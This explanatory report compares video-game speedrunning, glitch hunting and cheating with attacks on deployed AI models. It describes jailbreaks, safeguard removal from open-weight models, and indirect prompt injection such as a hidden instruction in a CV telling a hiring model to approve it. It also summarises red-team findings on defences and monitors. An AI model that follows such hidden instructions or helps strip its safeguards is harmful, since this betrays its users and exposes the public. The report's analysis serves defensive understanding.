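# What Game Exploits and Cheating Show About Attacks on Deployed AI Models

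## Game exploits and deployed AI models: the background

An exploit is a repeatable way to get a system to do something its makers did not intend, to the user's advantage. Video games have left an unusually long and public record of people looking for exploits. For decades, players have searched for faults that would help them finish a game faster than anyone else, make money, or beat stronger opponents. Game companies have fought many of these players and occasionally designed games to please them.

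Developers of AI models now face a very large public too. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Any of them can try to get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. How well the history of game exploits and cheating predicts the course of attacks on AI models depends on how similar the two situations are in who the attackers are, which parts of the system they can reach, and who suffers when they succeed.

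### Four groups of players

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible under rules that its players have agreed on. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* measures the time from the first button press the game requires to the last. Runners post videos of their attempts to online leaderboards, which keep separate records for each set of rules. In a "100%" run the player must complete the whole game, and in a "glitchless" run the player must play more or less as the makers intended. An "Any%" run allows any route to the ending, including through glitches. A glitch is a fault in a game's program that a player can trigger, and it becomes an exploit when someone uses it for gain.

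Glitches can make a game much shorter. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) lists a record of 41 seconds for finishing *Super Mario World*, a Nintendo game from 1990, without completing a single level. Runners mostly play on their own consoles with their own copies of the game, so a successful run harms nobody. It may do some good, since the community's events raise money for charity. The events also draw crowds, with about 50,000 people watching one run of the adventure game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (Scully-Blaker, 2016, *Re-curating the Accident*).

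Some spectators call all this cheating. Runners disagree, and they ban cheat software and devices from their runs. Scully-Blaker defends them by separating two kinds of rule. Implicit rules are what an ordinary player assumes about the game's world, such as that nobody can walk through a closed door. Explicit rules are what the program permits, which may include passing through a certain closed door after a perfectly timed sideways hop. A runner who does this breaks an implicit rule, but nobody can break an explicit one, because players can only do what the program permits. This defence is most persuasive when the runner is playing alone.

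Glitch hunters, some of whom are also runners, look for the faults that runners use. They mainly want to find glitches and understand them, and they too work on their own copies. Forward and colleagues describe them taking programs apart to see how they work and trying to recreate odd events that someone has reported once. Sometimes they repeat an action many times in case something goes wrong. They share results by word of mouth, in private chat channels, in videos and on fan-run wikis. Forward and colleagues classified 237 glitches in four *Super Mario* games from one such wiki. Some of this work feeds the tool-assisted speedrun, a run that its maker builds input by input in an emulator, which is a program that imitates a console and can pause, rewind and replay the game exactly. A glitch in an old single-player game harms no one, but a glitch in an online game may well harm someone once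 people other than hobbyists learn of it.

Those people include players who exploit online economies. Many online games run a permanent world on the company's computers, where thousands of players earn and trade currency and goods. Duping means using a fault in such a game to copy items or currency. Some dupers want to be rich inside the game, while others sell the copies for real money, which most game companies forbid. They cannot edit the company's records directly, so they have to find a sequence of permitted actions that leaves the records wrong. Duping harms other players because extra currency pushes prices up and extra copies of a rare item lower the value of those that people earned honestly. The company then has to find the copies and decide whom to punish. Far fewer people accept "the program allowed it" as a defense of duping.

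The fourth group uses cheats, which are outside software or hardware that gives a player information or abilities the game does not allow. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied online shooting games, where two types dominate. A wallhack shows the player where opponents are standing behind walls, and an aimbot aims the gun. Most cheaters subscribe to these programs rather than write them, paying $10 to $240 a month through professional-looking websites with customer reviews and status pages that show whether each cheat currently works. Collins and colleagues estimate that 80 such sites together have at least tens of thousands of customers a month.

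Cheat makers want sales, while buyers have more varied motives. NCC Group, a security company, mentions winning, making the game easier, spoiling it for others and getting back at other cheaters. Both makers and buyers work on the copy of the game on their own machines, but they harm opponents in shared matches and the game company, which loses those opponents' goodwill. Companies respond by banning the player's account or, since a new account is easy to open, by recording serial numbers from the player's computer and banning the machine. They get less help from the law. Collins and colleagues found that cheating in games is not a crime in most countries, with South Korea and China as the notable exceptions, and that lawsuits against sellers, mostly over copyright, have had mixed results.

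### Client and server

An online game consists of two programs, a client and a server. The client runs on the player's computer or console, where it draws the game's world and sends the player's commands to the server. The server runs on a computer that the game company controls, and it keeps the shared record of where everyone is and what they own.

How easily players can cheat depends largely on which jobs the game gives to the client and which to the server. NCC Group gives the example of a gunshot. In a careless design, the client sends the server a message that its player has hit another player for 200 points of damage. A cheater can alter the client to send that message without firing a shot. In a safer design, which engineers call an authoritative server, the client reports only that its player fired in a certain direction. The server already holds both players' positions and the type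 of weapon, and it calculates whether the shot hit and how much damage it did, so a false claim of damage has no effect. The server also keeps track of players' health in the online game *World of Warcraft*, so players cannot give themselves more by overwriting a number on their own machines, according to a hacking handbook quoted in Ten Ton Hammer's *Book Review*.

Companies could in principle run every calculation on the server, but each one would add a round trip over the internet, and players of fast games would notice the delay. The client therefore holds more information than its player should see. In a shooting game, an opponent around the corner may come into view within a fraction of a second, so the server sends the opponent's position in advance. A wallhack only has to draw positions already in the computer's memory.

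Encryption does not solve this, as Koster explains in *How to hack an MMO* (an MMO is a massively multiplayer online game). The server encrypts a message and sends it to the player's computer, where the client has to decrypt it before it can draw anything. The company has supplied both the secret message and the means of reading it, so a cheater can wait for the client to decrypt the message and then read it from memory. Koster (2008) repeated an old saying among designers, "The client is in the hands of the enemy," while disclaiming credit for it. Keeping the rules on the server does not keep them secret forever, either. Koster warns in *The Laws of Online World Design* that players will decode every formula in a game by experiment.

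Security researchers classify cheats as "man-at-the-end" attacks, in which the attacker controls the machine running the defender's program. Someone who spreads a computer virus has to get past the machine's owner, but with a cheat the owner is the attacker and helps the attack, as the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out.

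Anti-cheat is the general name for software and procedures that block, detect or punish cheats. Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, sort the technical side into four families:

- detection on the server, for example by flagging players whose aim is too good
- measures that make the client harder to read or alter
- drivers that run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, and watch the rest of the player's computer from there
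- special hardware that shields part of the program even from the machine's owner

### Deployed AI models

An AI model is a computer program that has learned to do a task from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. This report mostly concerns large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training a model adjusts its parameters, or weights, a very large collection of numbers that store what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A deployed model is one that its developer has put into use.

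A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it over the internet, either by typing into a chat window or by connecting their own software through a programming interface. They send inputs and receive outputs but never hold the model's weights. In game terms, nearly everything that matters is on the server. The provider can record what users send, change the model for everyone at once, and close accounts.

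An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone can run and alter a copy. As with a game sold on a cartridge, the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent tests.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account rules meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, often by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. Separate filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Providers also watch for signs of misuse and cut off users who persist. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train the model further to undo its refusals, and no provider is watching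 their accounts.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a whole field of harm, so an attacker needs to find only one. As a harmless example, suppose a shop tells its customer-service chatbot to keep its operating instructions private, and a customer finds a message that makes the chatbot print them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* describes this kind of attack as "direct" prompt injection. The term "prompt injection" is used loosely, but its narrower and more useful sense covers only what the centre calls the indirect kind.

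Prompt injection here means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden an instruction in a CV to approve it. The recruiter never sees the instruction, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV. This can work because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

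*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports on a study of 200,000 résumés from a hiring platform, at least 1% of which contained hidden instructions or keywords. Some of those applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it, and the researchers deliberately did not test whether the hidden text worked. This kind of prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the model's user, here the recruiter, is the victim rather than the attacker.

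A red team is a group that a developer or an outside body asks to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated counting method. The method matters because an attacker who gets ten tries at each target will normally succeed more often than one who gets a single try. Researchers also ask whether an attack on one model transfers, meaning that it also works on another.

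Few authors have compared attackers of AI models with game players group by group, so the pairing in this table is an interpretation rather than a published result. The table describes typical cases, and some people in every row differ from them.

| Group | Goal | Access | Feedback | Usual penalty | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrunners | Record times | Own copy of the game | Immediate, with unlimited retries | Rejected run | Nobody |
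| Glitch hunters | New glitches | Own copy, often in an emulator | Immediate, with exact replay | None | Nobody directly |
| Exploiters of online economies | In-game wealth, sometimes real money | Company's server, through the client | Immediate, but the company may notice too | Ban, loss of the goods | Other players, the company |
| Makers and buyers of cheats | Sales for makers, mostly wins for buyers | Client on their own machine | Quick on whether the cheat works, slower on detection | Account or hardware ban, occasionally a lawsuit | Opponents, the company |
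| Jailbreakers of hosted models | Forbidden help, curiosity or research | Provider's server, through inputs only | A reply to each attempt, which the provider can log | Closed account | Anyone from nobody to the general public |
| People who strip safeguards from open-weight models | A model that does not refuse, or research | Complete private copy | Immediate, private and unlimited | None that the developer can easily enforce | Anyone from nobody to the general public |
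| Authors of prompt injections | Control over someone else's model | Only the material the model reads | Often none | Varies, and the author may be hard to trace | The model's user |

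## Three views of what the game record shows

People who write about speedrunning, cheating or AI security hold roughly three views on what happens when a large and determined public looks for exploits. The inevitability view is that such a public will break any system it can reach, and plans should assume as much. The cost view is that nobody can eliminate exploits, but good defence makes them expensive, rare and short-lived. The disanalogy view is that games differ so much from AI models that their record is a poor guide.

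These names are for convenience, and the people below do not use them. Several of these people hold parts of more than one view. Almost all of them write about games, AI, or software in general, without comparing games and AI models.

### The inevitability view

In its treatment of games, this view starts from a similarity between speedrunning and professional security work. Vulnerability researchers search software for faults that an attacker could use, often so that the maker can fix them. *Speedrunners are vulnerability researchers, they just don't know it yet* (2025), an anonymous essay signed "a Senior Cyber Engineer", argues that glitch hunting is both vulnerability research and reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates by taking it apart.

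On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter dismissed the essay as marketing for a start-up, but others strengthened its case. A co-author of the fastest tool-assisted speedrun of *Super Metroid* wrote that the work "straight up is vulnerability research". That run uses a timing fault in the game's animation system to make the console execute the player's button presses as instructions. Other commenters objected that most runners only practise tricks somebody else found, and one estimated that these runners make up 95% of the community. That objection is compatible with the inevitability view, because a few people finding tricks and many copying them are enough to break a game.

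Security professionals have made the same comparison. *SpeedRunners*, a 2024 talk at BSides Cape Town, likened speedrunners' mix of accident, experiment and code analysis to the hunt for vulnerabilities. *From Minecraft to Metasploit*, by the security testing firm Pen Test Partners, recommends game hacking as a way to start a security career. Some evidence also suggests that players find things the professionals have missed. Forward and colleagues studied how glitches in *Super Mario* games relate to conventional software bugs, and the University of Bristol's *Super Mario hackers' tricks could protect software from bugs, study finds* reports that they had to add seven categories of weakness that nobody had specified before.

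Players also put in hours that few employers would pay for. Karnofsky's *Tool-assisted speedrunning* describes a run of *Mega Man 2*, the sixth its community had published for that game. The player who made it worked on it for years with help from several others, and one stage delayed them for about a year. The run was 28.21 seconds faster than the previous one, and others have since cut about another minute. Karnofsky guesses that some speedruns have taken more time to make than the games themselves.

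In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, the essayist Gwern gives a reason to expect that this work will usually have something to find. Hackers, speedrunners, burglars and stage magicians share a habit of mind. They ignore the familiar objects that a system appears to consist of, work out what it is really made of, and use those parts to change it. A burglar ignores a hotel room's locked door and cuts through the plasterboard beside it with a knife. The maker of a tool-assisted speedrun treats a game's walls, speed limits and fixed order of levels as values in the console's memory that some sequence of moves might overwrite.

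According to Gwern, such backdoors "must exist unless carefully engineered away", because the properties people rely on exist only at the level of the familiar objects. A computer may deny a user permission to open a file, but permission does not exist in the circuits underneath, which only switch one way or another. An attacker can start from a level below the one where the rule applies.

Gwern's examples cover games, computers, locks and people, but not chatbots, so extending the point to language models is an inference, though a small one. "It refuses dangerous requests" describes how a model usually behaves, but the model itself consists only of numbers that determine the next word. The "unless" in Gwern's sentence also allows for exceptions that could help defenders. One of the Hacker News commenters pointed out that people have proved some programs correct.

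The strongest support from AI research comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Designers usually test a new defence against attacks that worked on earlier models and report how few succeed. Nasr and colleagues object to this method because real attackers study the defence and change their approach until something works. They therefore use the standard from cryptography and computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers cannot reliably beat it, even when they know how it works and have plenty of computing power. None of the 12 published defences they tested met that standard, although the designers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

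Nasr and colleagues deliberately do not consider how hard each defence was to break. They write that a defence does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours. They add that no experiment can prove a defence sound, and that at best a test can "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Their account of who finds attacks also resembles glitch hunting. In earlier research on image recognition, simple algorithms beat defences far more effectively than people could. With language models, creative trial and error by people still worked better in 2025, and the more than 500 entrants in the team's online contest together outdid the team's automated search. Carlini also co-wrote the last level of Microcorruption, an online hacking game. One of the people behind the game recalled on Hacker News that game developers did better at it than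 everyone except elite vulnerability researchers.

None of these writers makes the whole argument from *Super Mario* to chatbots. Nasr and colleagues do not fully accept the inevitability view. They think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they hope harder tests will help people develop reliable defences.

### The cost view

Anti-cheat teams generally know that working cheats for their games are on sale, but they can influence how hard it is to make, sell and use one. *Outsmarting the System*, a WeAreDevelopers conference talk, presents the fight against cheating as a model for computer security in general.

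A business that sells cheats has costs and a reputation. If the game's makers keep changing the anti-cheat, the seller has to keep paying programmers to update the cheat. If the anti-cheat detects the cheat, customers lose their accounts and may stop paying. Collins and colleagues judged anti-cheat systems in similar economic terms, by comparing their strength with the prices of the cheats that beat them. A defence can do well on this measure even if a cheat is always for sale.

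Some people who test AI safeguards now describe them in similar terms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) speaks for a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that has found a jailbreak for every model it has tried. Davies still sees real progress, because the time required rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The increase came from companies' investment in filters and extra training, with little contribution from the models' growing intelligence. This favors the cost view, since it means that a developer can get more protection by spending more. Davies also warns that attackers have improved each time defenders have, and thinks a solution is still a long way off.

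Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, goes further. Gleave argued for much of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave calls the contest "defense dominant" for one kind of misuse, in which someone gets detailed help with a harmful project over many messages.

Part of the reason is how much the attacker has to achieve. In the older research on images, an attacker added faint noise to a picture and needed only one wrong label from the classifier. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to identify the harmful aim and keep producing useful answers for thousands of words, while other programs check its output and written reasoning. Gleave has found that a jailbroken model is very likely to mention the harmful plan in that reasoning, where a monitor can detect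 it.

Repairs have also become faster. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a provider can cheaply retrain the separate filters around it. Gleave compares a jailbreak to a zero-day, a software fault that attackers discover before the maker has a fix. Criminals can use a zero-day quietly against a few targets, but if they use it against millions, somebody will notice and the maker will repair it. Gleave says FAR.AI takes weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, and attackers can then use it only for a limited time.

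Gleave admits large exceptions. A persistent expert with enough money can still get through, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same help, so a filter that stops the attackers will also obstruct the defenders.

Gleave could accept most of what Nasr and colleagues found. They ask whether a defence can withstand the strongest attacker, whatever the expense, while Gleave asks who can afford an attack and how long it will keep working. A developer who mainly fears a foreign intelligence service should want the test that Nasr and colleagues propose, but one who mainly fears thousands of amateurs can learn more from what an attack costs. Neither Davies nor Gleave draws on video games, so the comparison with anti-cheat comes from outside their work.

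### The disanalogy view

A console game is a fixed program, so the same button presses from the same starting state produce the same result. Tool-assisted speedruns depend on this repeatability. It also helps the game's makers, who can replay a glitch, find the faulty lines and rewrite them. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, once defenders have patched a software fault, they "deny it to attackers forever".

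In December 2024, for example, a speedrunner finished *Subnautica*, an underwater survival game, in 28 minutes using a version from September 2018. A Hacker News commenter presumed that the runner had chosen the old version because later updates had removed the glitches.

A language model's behaviour comes from weights that training has adjusted together, so there is no single faulty line to rewrite. The model also usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff writes, "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." Schulhoff founded HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models, and is also one of Nasr's co-authors.

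Schulhoff argues that programmers who fix a bug can be almost certain it is gone, whereas developers who try to fix a model can be almost certain the problem remains. His example is Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI model. Outsiders reported a prompt injection and Perplexity said it had fixed the problem, but the attack still worked. The same thing happened after the next report. Schulhoff compares AI with ordinary software and does not discuss games, so his argument applies to games only because they are also ordinary software.

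David C makes a narrower case, which covers only prompt injection. Security engineers often liken it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database in a form that it will never treat as a command, and these attacks have become rare since peaking around 2010. Language models have no such separation between text and commands, so David C suspects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises limiting what a model could do if an attack succeeds, and not using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

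The history of the telephone network suggests that this might change if developers build models differently. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* describes how callers could once control AT&T's switches by whistling, because voices and commands shared a channel. The company could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but neither solved the problem. Whistling stopped working after a redesign moved the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

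These differences make models look harder to defend than games, but other differences make them look easier. An attacker cannot pause a hosted model, rewind it or study it in private. Because the model's answers vary randomly, an attack that worked a minute earlier may fail, although an attacker who was refused also has a reason to try again.

The speedrunning record may exaggerate what attackers can do. One Hacker News commenter noted that games that are 20 or 30 years old have none of the protections of modern software, and that today's glitch hunters start from decades of other people's findings. Another observed that Nintendo usually does not care if people take its old games apart. Much of the record therefore shows what a crowd can do to a system that nobody defends any more. The disanalogy view is consistent with being either more or less worried about AI models than the history of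 games would suggest.

### Where the views part

The disagreement depends on several questions for which there is evidence, including whether exploiters need a private copy of what they attack. Speedrunners own copies of the games they exploit. If their success depends on unlimited private practice, the inevitability view fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones, whose attackers have to practise where the provider can observe them.

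It also matters whether testing before release can find the faults the public will find. A developer in DBLTAP's *Speedrunning Is Changing the Game Industry* says speedrunners know how to find faults "sometimes better than us". If paid testers could still catch most of these faults, a developer could prevent most breaks by testing for longer.

If Gwern's argument is right, a complex system will contain many faults, but the supply may still be limited. A game that no longer changes has a finite amount of code, so its players might eventually run out of useful glitches. If a system does change, its defenders might fix faults faster than new ones appear. For AI models, this depends on whether fixes last, which Schulhoff denies and Gleave partly affirms. Fixes can also inconvenience honest users. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system classified this as a sensitive biology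 question and switched to a less capable model.

The cost view is right only if stronger defences raise the price of an exploit and the higher price deters people. Schulhoff reports that filters slowed the entrants in live contests without discouraging them. But contest entrants came to attack something, and a criminal with a limited budget may give up sooner. Defenders can also raise the price by detecting and banning exploiters. Gleave considers account bans weak for now because resellers supply new accounts, and would require a minimum deposit from every new customer.

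How much a break matters depends on whether someone can undo the damage. A game company may be able to delete copied gold, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a person has read them. Even someone convinced that breaks are inevitable can plan for them without much alarm if the damage is repairable. Otherwise, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon may do lasting harm.

Much also depends on who finds the exploits and whether they report them. Speedrunners mostly share their discoveries. One Hacker News commenter had found security researchers open and collaborative too, but another said that the money from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported faults, had made them secretive. A third said that the developers of *Rust*, a multiplayer game, had asked players to publish exploits on YouTube and had ended up with a game fairly resistant to duping. The makers of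 an AI model could benefit in the same way if the people who jailbreak it tell them how, but some of those people will have good reasons not to.

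## Do exploiters need a private copy they can replay?

Speedrunners and glitch hunters can replay any moment in their own copy of a game as often as they like, without anyone else seeing their failed attempts. Users of a hosted AI model have no such copy, and how much this limits them depends on what glitch hunters use their copies for.

### From accident to method

Many glitches are found by accident. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a forum thread on TASVideos, a website that publishes tool-assisted speedruns, one experienced player lists 17 finds and explains how most of them came about. Roughly seven began with luck or casual play. Several others came from deliberately making two things happen on the same frame, such as dying while picking up an item. A frame is one of the still images a game displays, usually 30 or 60 per second.

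The player also advises others not to dismiss oddities. While streaming the role-playing game *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga*, the player noticed a strange effect and ignored it. The player saw it again while working on a tool-assisted run, experimented with it, and eventually found a way to skip half the game.

An accident is of little use until someone can repeat it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* describes how Scott Buchanan, who posts videos as pannenkoek2012, and 12 collaborators go about this in *Super Mario 64*, a Nintendo game from 1996. They want to finish it with as few presses of the jump button as possible. They rely on four tools:

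- A save state is a snapshot of the console's memory. Loading it returns the game to exactly that moment, so a failed attempt costs a few seconds.
- Frame advance moves the game forward one frame at a time, which gives the player as long as necessary to choose each input.
- A memory viewer shows the numbers behind the picture, such as Mario's exact position.
- An input file records every button press. Anyone who plays the file back in the emulator gets the same result.

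With these tools, the group can change one detail of a scene and see whether the glitch still happens. In one case, a speedrunner's video showed Mario diving to grab a walking bomb, which vanished and reappeared nearby. Four or five people tried to recreate the scene without knowing which details mattered. Buchanan then remembered a similar glitch involving Mario's hat, which led the group to the cause. The game stores the position where Mario last held something and places an object there when he lets go of it. It normally updates this position while he carries the object, but if he grabs the bomb and bumps his head on the same frame, he drops it before the update. The bomb then appears wherever he last held something else. Buchanan now does this on purpose to save button presses.

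Once a glitch is in an input file, Buchanan can pass it to Tyler Kehne, a programmer in the group, who finds the instructions that cause it. Kehne has also started from the program, studying it until he spotted a possible glitch. *Super Mario 64* stores Mario's position as a number with a very wide range, but it keeps only 16 binary digits when it checks for ground beneath him. Those digits can distinguish only 65,536 values, so a Mario who is 65,536 units outside the map counts as standing on it. According to Forward and colleagues, a runner would need 12 hours to build up enough speed to get him there, so nobody is likely to discover the glitch by playing normally.

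### What 237 Mario glitches have in common

Forward and colleagues classified the programming mistakes behind 237 glitches from a fan-run wiki. The glitches come from four games, which in order of release are *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), *Super Mario Bros. 3*, *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. The researchers gave each glitch a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software fault, and wrote a new label where none fitted. They ended up with 32 labels, seven of them new, and sorted these into the broader categories of an older scheme.

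| Category | What goes wrong | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario 64* | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | Events happen in an order the program does not handle | 28% | 54% | 45% |
| Errors | The program copes badly with an unexpected situation | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Input validation and representation | The program trusts a bad value or stores a number badly | 50% | 5% | 18% |
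| Code quality | The game's logic lacks a check or mixes up two objects | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Environment | A level's layout leaves a gap | 3% | 14% | 8% |
| Misuse of another part of the program | The program ignores a warning value | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |

The seven new labels account for 58 of the 237 glitches. The most common, with 20, covers objects whose boundaries are in the wrong place, so that Mario can squeeze past a gate or climb a roof. The others cover:

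- running out of room for new objects
- failing to check a condition again after it may have changed
- leaving one state before the next is ready
- correcting an impossible situation in a way that creates another
- giving two different objects the same behaviour
- doing what the programmer intended with a surprising result

Forward and colleagues think that most of these could occur in other software, but that the boundary problem is largely specific to games.

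The mix of faults changed as the games grew. *Super Mario Bros.* has just over 8,000 lines of code, while a reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has more than 600,000. Forward and colleagues suggest that experience and better programming tools removed many simple mistakes, while the larger program gave its parts more ways to interfere with one another. Replay is most useful for finding these interactions, because a timing fault may appear only when two events fall on exactly the right frames.

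The sample includes only glitches that fans found and thought worth recording on the wiki. The researchers reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games, but lacked the skill to reproduce the *Super Mario 64* glitches. They inferred each glitch's cause from what happens on the screen, without inspecting the code. Wiki entries usually point to a video demonstration, so the sample probably leaves out accidents that nobody could repeat, which biases it on the question of replay.

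In *Super Mario Bros.*, a timing fault lets Mario jump off walls, which the designers did not plan. On every frame, the game moves him according to his speed without checking for walls. If he ends up inside one, a later step pushes him out. The code for jumping runs before that correction and checks only whether there is a block directly beneath him. When Mario runs into a brick wall fast enough, he is slightly inside it for one frame, with his foot on the edge of a brick. If the player presses jump on that frame, the check finds a block under his foot and Mario jumps.

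The other glitch lets Mario win a race in zero seconds. In *Super Mario 64*, a turtle called Koopa the Quick races Mario to a flagpole. Coming near Koopa triggers the race, but if Mario is in the air, the clock doesn't start until he lands. A player can fly past Koopa, travel from cannon to cannon without landing, and come down at the flagpole, where the race starts and ends at once. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because the program checks a condition and acts on it later, when it may no longer hold. Forward and colleagues found 17 such glitches in *Super Mario 64* and none in the three older games.

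A player with an ordinary console could find the wall jump by accident, and could plan the cannon route with patience and a good knowledge of the level. Other glitches leave much less room for error.

### The credits warp

In *Super Mario World*, players can skip almost the whole game by making the console run a program that they enter through the controller. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *Submission #6432*, explain how their tool-assisted run does this in under 42 seconds:

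1. Mario has a dinosaur, Yoshi, that eats enemies and coins. Yoshi starts to eat a coin, but Mario grabs it first, which leaves an empty entry on Yoshi's tongue.
2. A Charging Chuck, an enemy that Yoshi cannot normally eat, appears at that moment and fills the empty entry. Yoshi swallows it.
3. The game looks up the effect of eating a Chuck. No such effect exists, so the console jumps to an address that has no memory behind it.
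4. With nothing there to read, the processor takes whatever value last passed along its wiring and treats it as an instruction. These leftover values depend partly on where Mario and Yoshi are and which buttons the player is holding.
5. If all of these are exactly right, a long series of junk instructions leads the processor to the place where the console stores raw button presses.
6. The processor now carries out the button presses as instructions. Over three frames, they form a short program that starts the closing credits.

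The makers made 23,139 "rerecords", the website's count of how often someone returned to an earlier point and recorded again from there. That is about 550 for each second of the finished run, which was eight frames faster than the one before it. Even so, their emulator was an imperfect copy of the console. They also wrote programs that needed only two frames, and these worked in the emulator but failed on a real console. Masterjun's notes on TASVideos about a previous credits run give an earlier example. The run Masterjun was replacing relied on a fault in the emulator, so it could not work on a console.

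People later learned to perform a credits warp by hand. bram.us' *Super Mario World "Credits Warp"* (2015) describes a version in which the game runs the positions of objects as code, so the player writes the program by placing those objects precisely. A player called Jeffw356 did it first in an emulator. In January 2015, SethBling repeated it on an original console in just under six minutes, according to Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from inside* (2015). It took practice, and The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes* mentions a video of SethBling attempting the trick for six hours straight. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* explains a later variation that took less than a minute, for which SethBling used extra controllers with certain buttons held down.

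SethBling's console could not rewind or advance frame by frame. Players needed exact replay to work out this exploit, but not to carry it out. An attacker might likewise develop an exploit on a private copy and then use it on a system that only its owner controls.

### When a find will not repeat

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks the way to the last part of the game. Players spent about five years looking for a way through, according to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*, and there was a bounty of at least $800 for finding one. In August 2016, a speedrunner called Girtana1 posted a video that showed the hero on the far side of the barrier, but not how he had got there. Other players were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. Then another speedrunner, LinkOscuro, also got through in the game's high-definition remake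 by sliding into the barrier at high speed. Neither runner could explain how to do it reliably.

The problem remained unsolved until April 2017, when Girtana1 got through again while running software that recorded every controller input. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that other runners studied the recording and soon had a fairly consistent method, which involved lining up with a nearby wall before sliding. They had made less progress in the previous eight months, when they had no record of the inputs.

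The method needed a trick that does not exist in the original GameCube version. Kotaku Australia explains that players of that version eventually found a different solution. They fire so many arrows that the game removes other objects, including the barrier, to free memory.

In 2013, a speedrunner called DOTA_Teabag was playing a level of *Super Mario 64* when Mario suddenly shot up to a higher platform. Height is hard to gain without the jump button, so Buchanan thought the glitch, known as the "upwarp", could be a major discovery. He offered $1,000 to the first person who could reproduce it and asked for entries as emulator recordings of the inputs, according to Nintendo Life's *Mario 64 speedrunner offers cash reward to anyone who can recreate mysterious* (2015). Nobody had succeeded by September 2021, when Nintendo Life covered the story again in *A rogue space particle could be responsible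 for this unsolved Super Mario* (2021).

Buchanan did find a way to imitate the leap, by changing a single bit of Mario's height from one to zero at the right moment. Most people therefore think that something flipped that bit in the console's memory, and a popular theory is that it was a cosmic ray. In a discussion on TASVideos, players who know the game's code well reject the cosmic ray theory and suspect a defect in the equipment or an electrical disturbance. They say that people have spent many hundreds of hours searching a reconstruction of the game's source code for another cause without finding one.

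One participant doubted that anyone could understand the code well enough to rule out a glitch, and noted that the only frame-by-frame recreation they knew of had stopped after 30 of about 300 frames. The majority still has the better case. The program always does the same thing with the same inputs, so the other participants could look for a route to the upwarp, fail to find one, and reasonably conclude that the cause lay outside the software.

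### Letting programs search

People do most of this work by hand, even though a fast computer with an emulator can replay a game far more often than any person. Software engineers commonly look for faults by fuzzing, which is giving a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for trouble. Forward and colleagues write that glitch hunters do not typically use it. One reason may be that the engineering and speedrunning communities have little contact. Another is that the usual sign of trouble is a crash, and game designers try to keep their games running whatever the player does. Mario passing through a wall does not crash the game, so a fuzzer needs some other way to detect the glitch.

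Someone suggested fuzzing for the upwarp, using a program that would track Mario's height and stop when he reached the higher platform. But even if a player had only two choices on each of 300 frames, there would be 2<sup>300</sup> possible input sequences, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, so a search needs guidance about which inputs to try.

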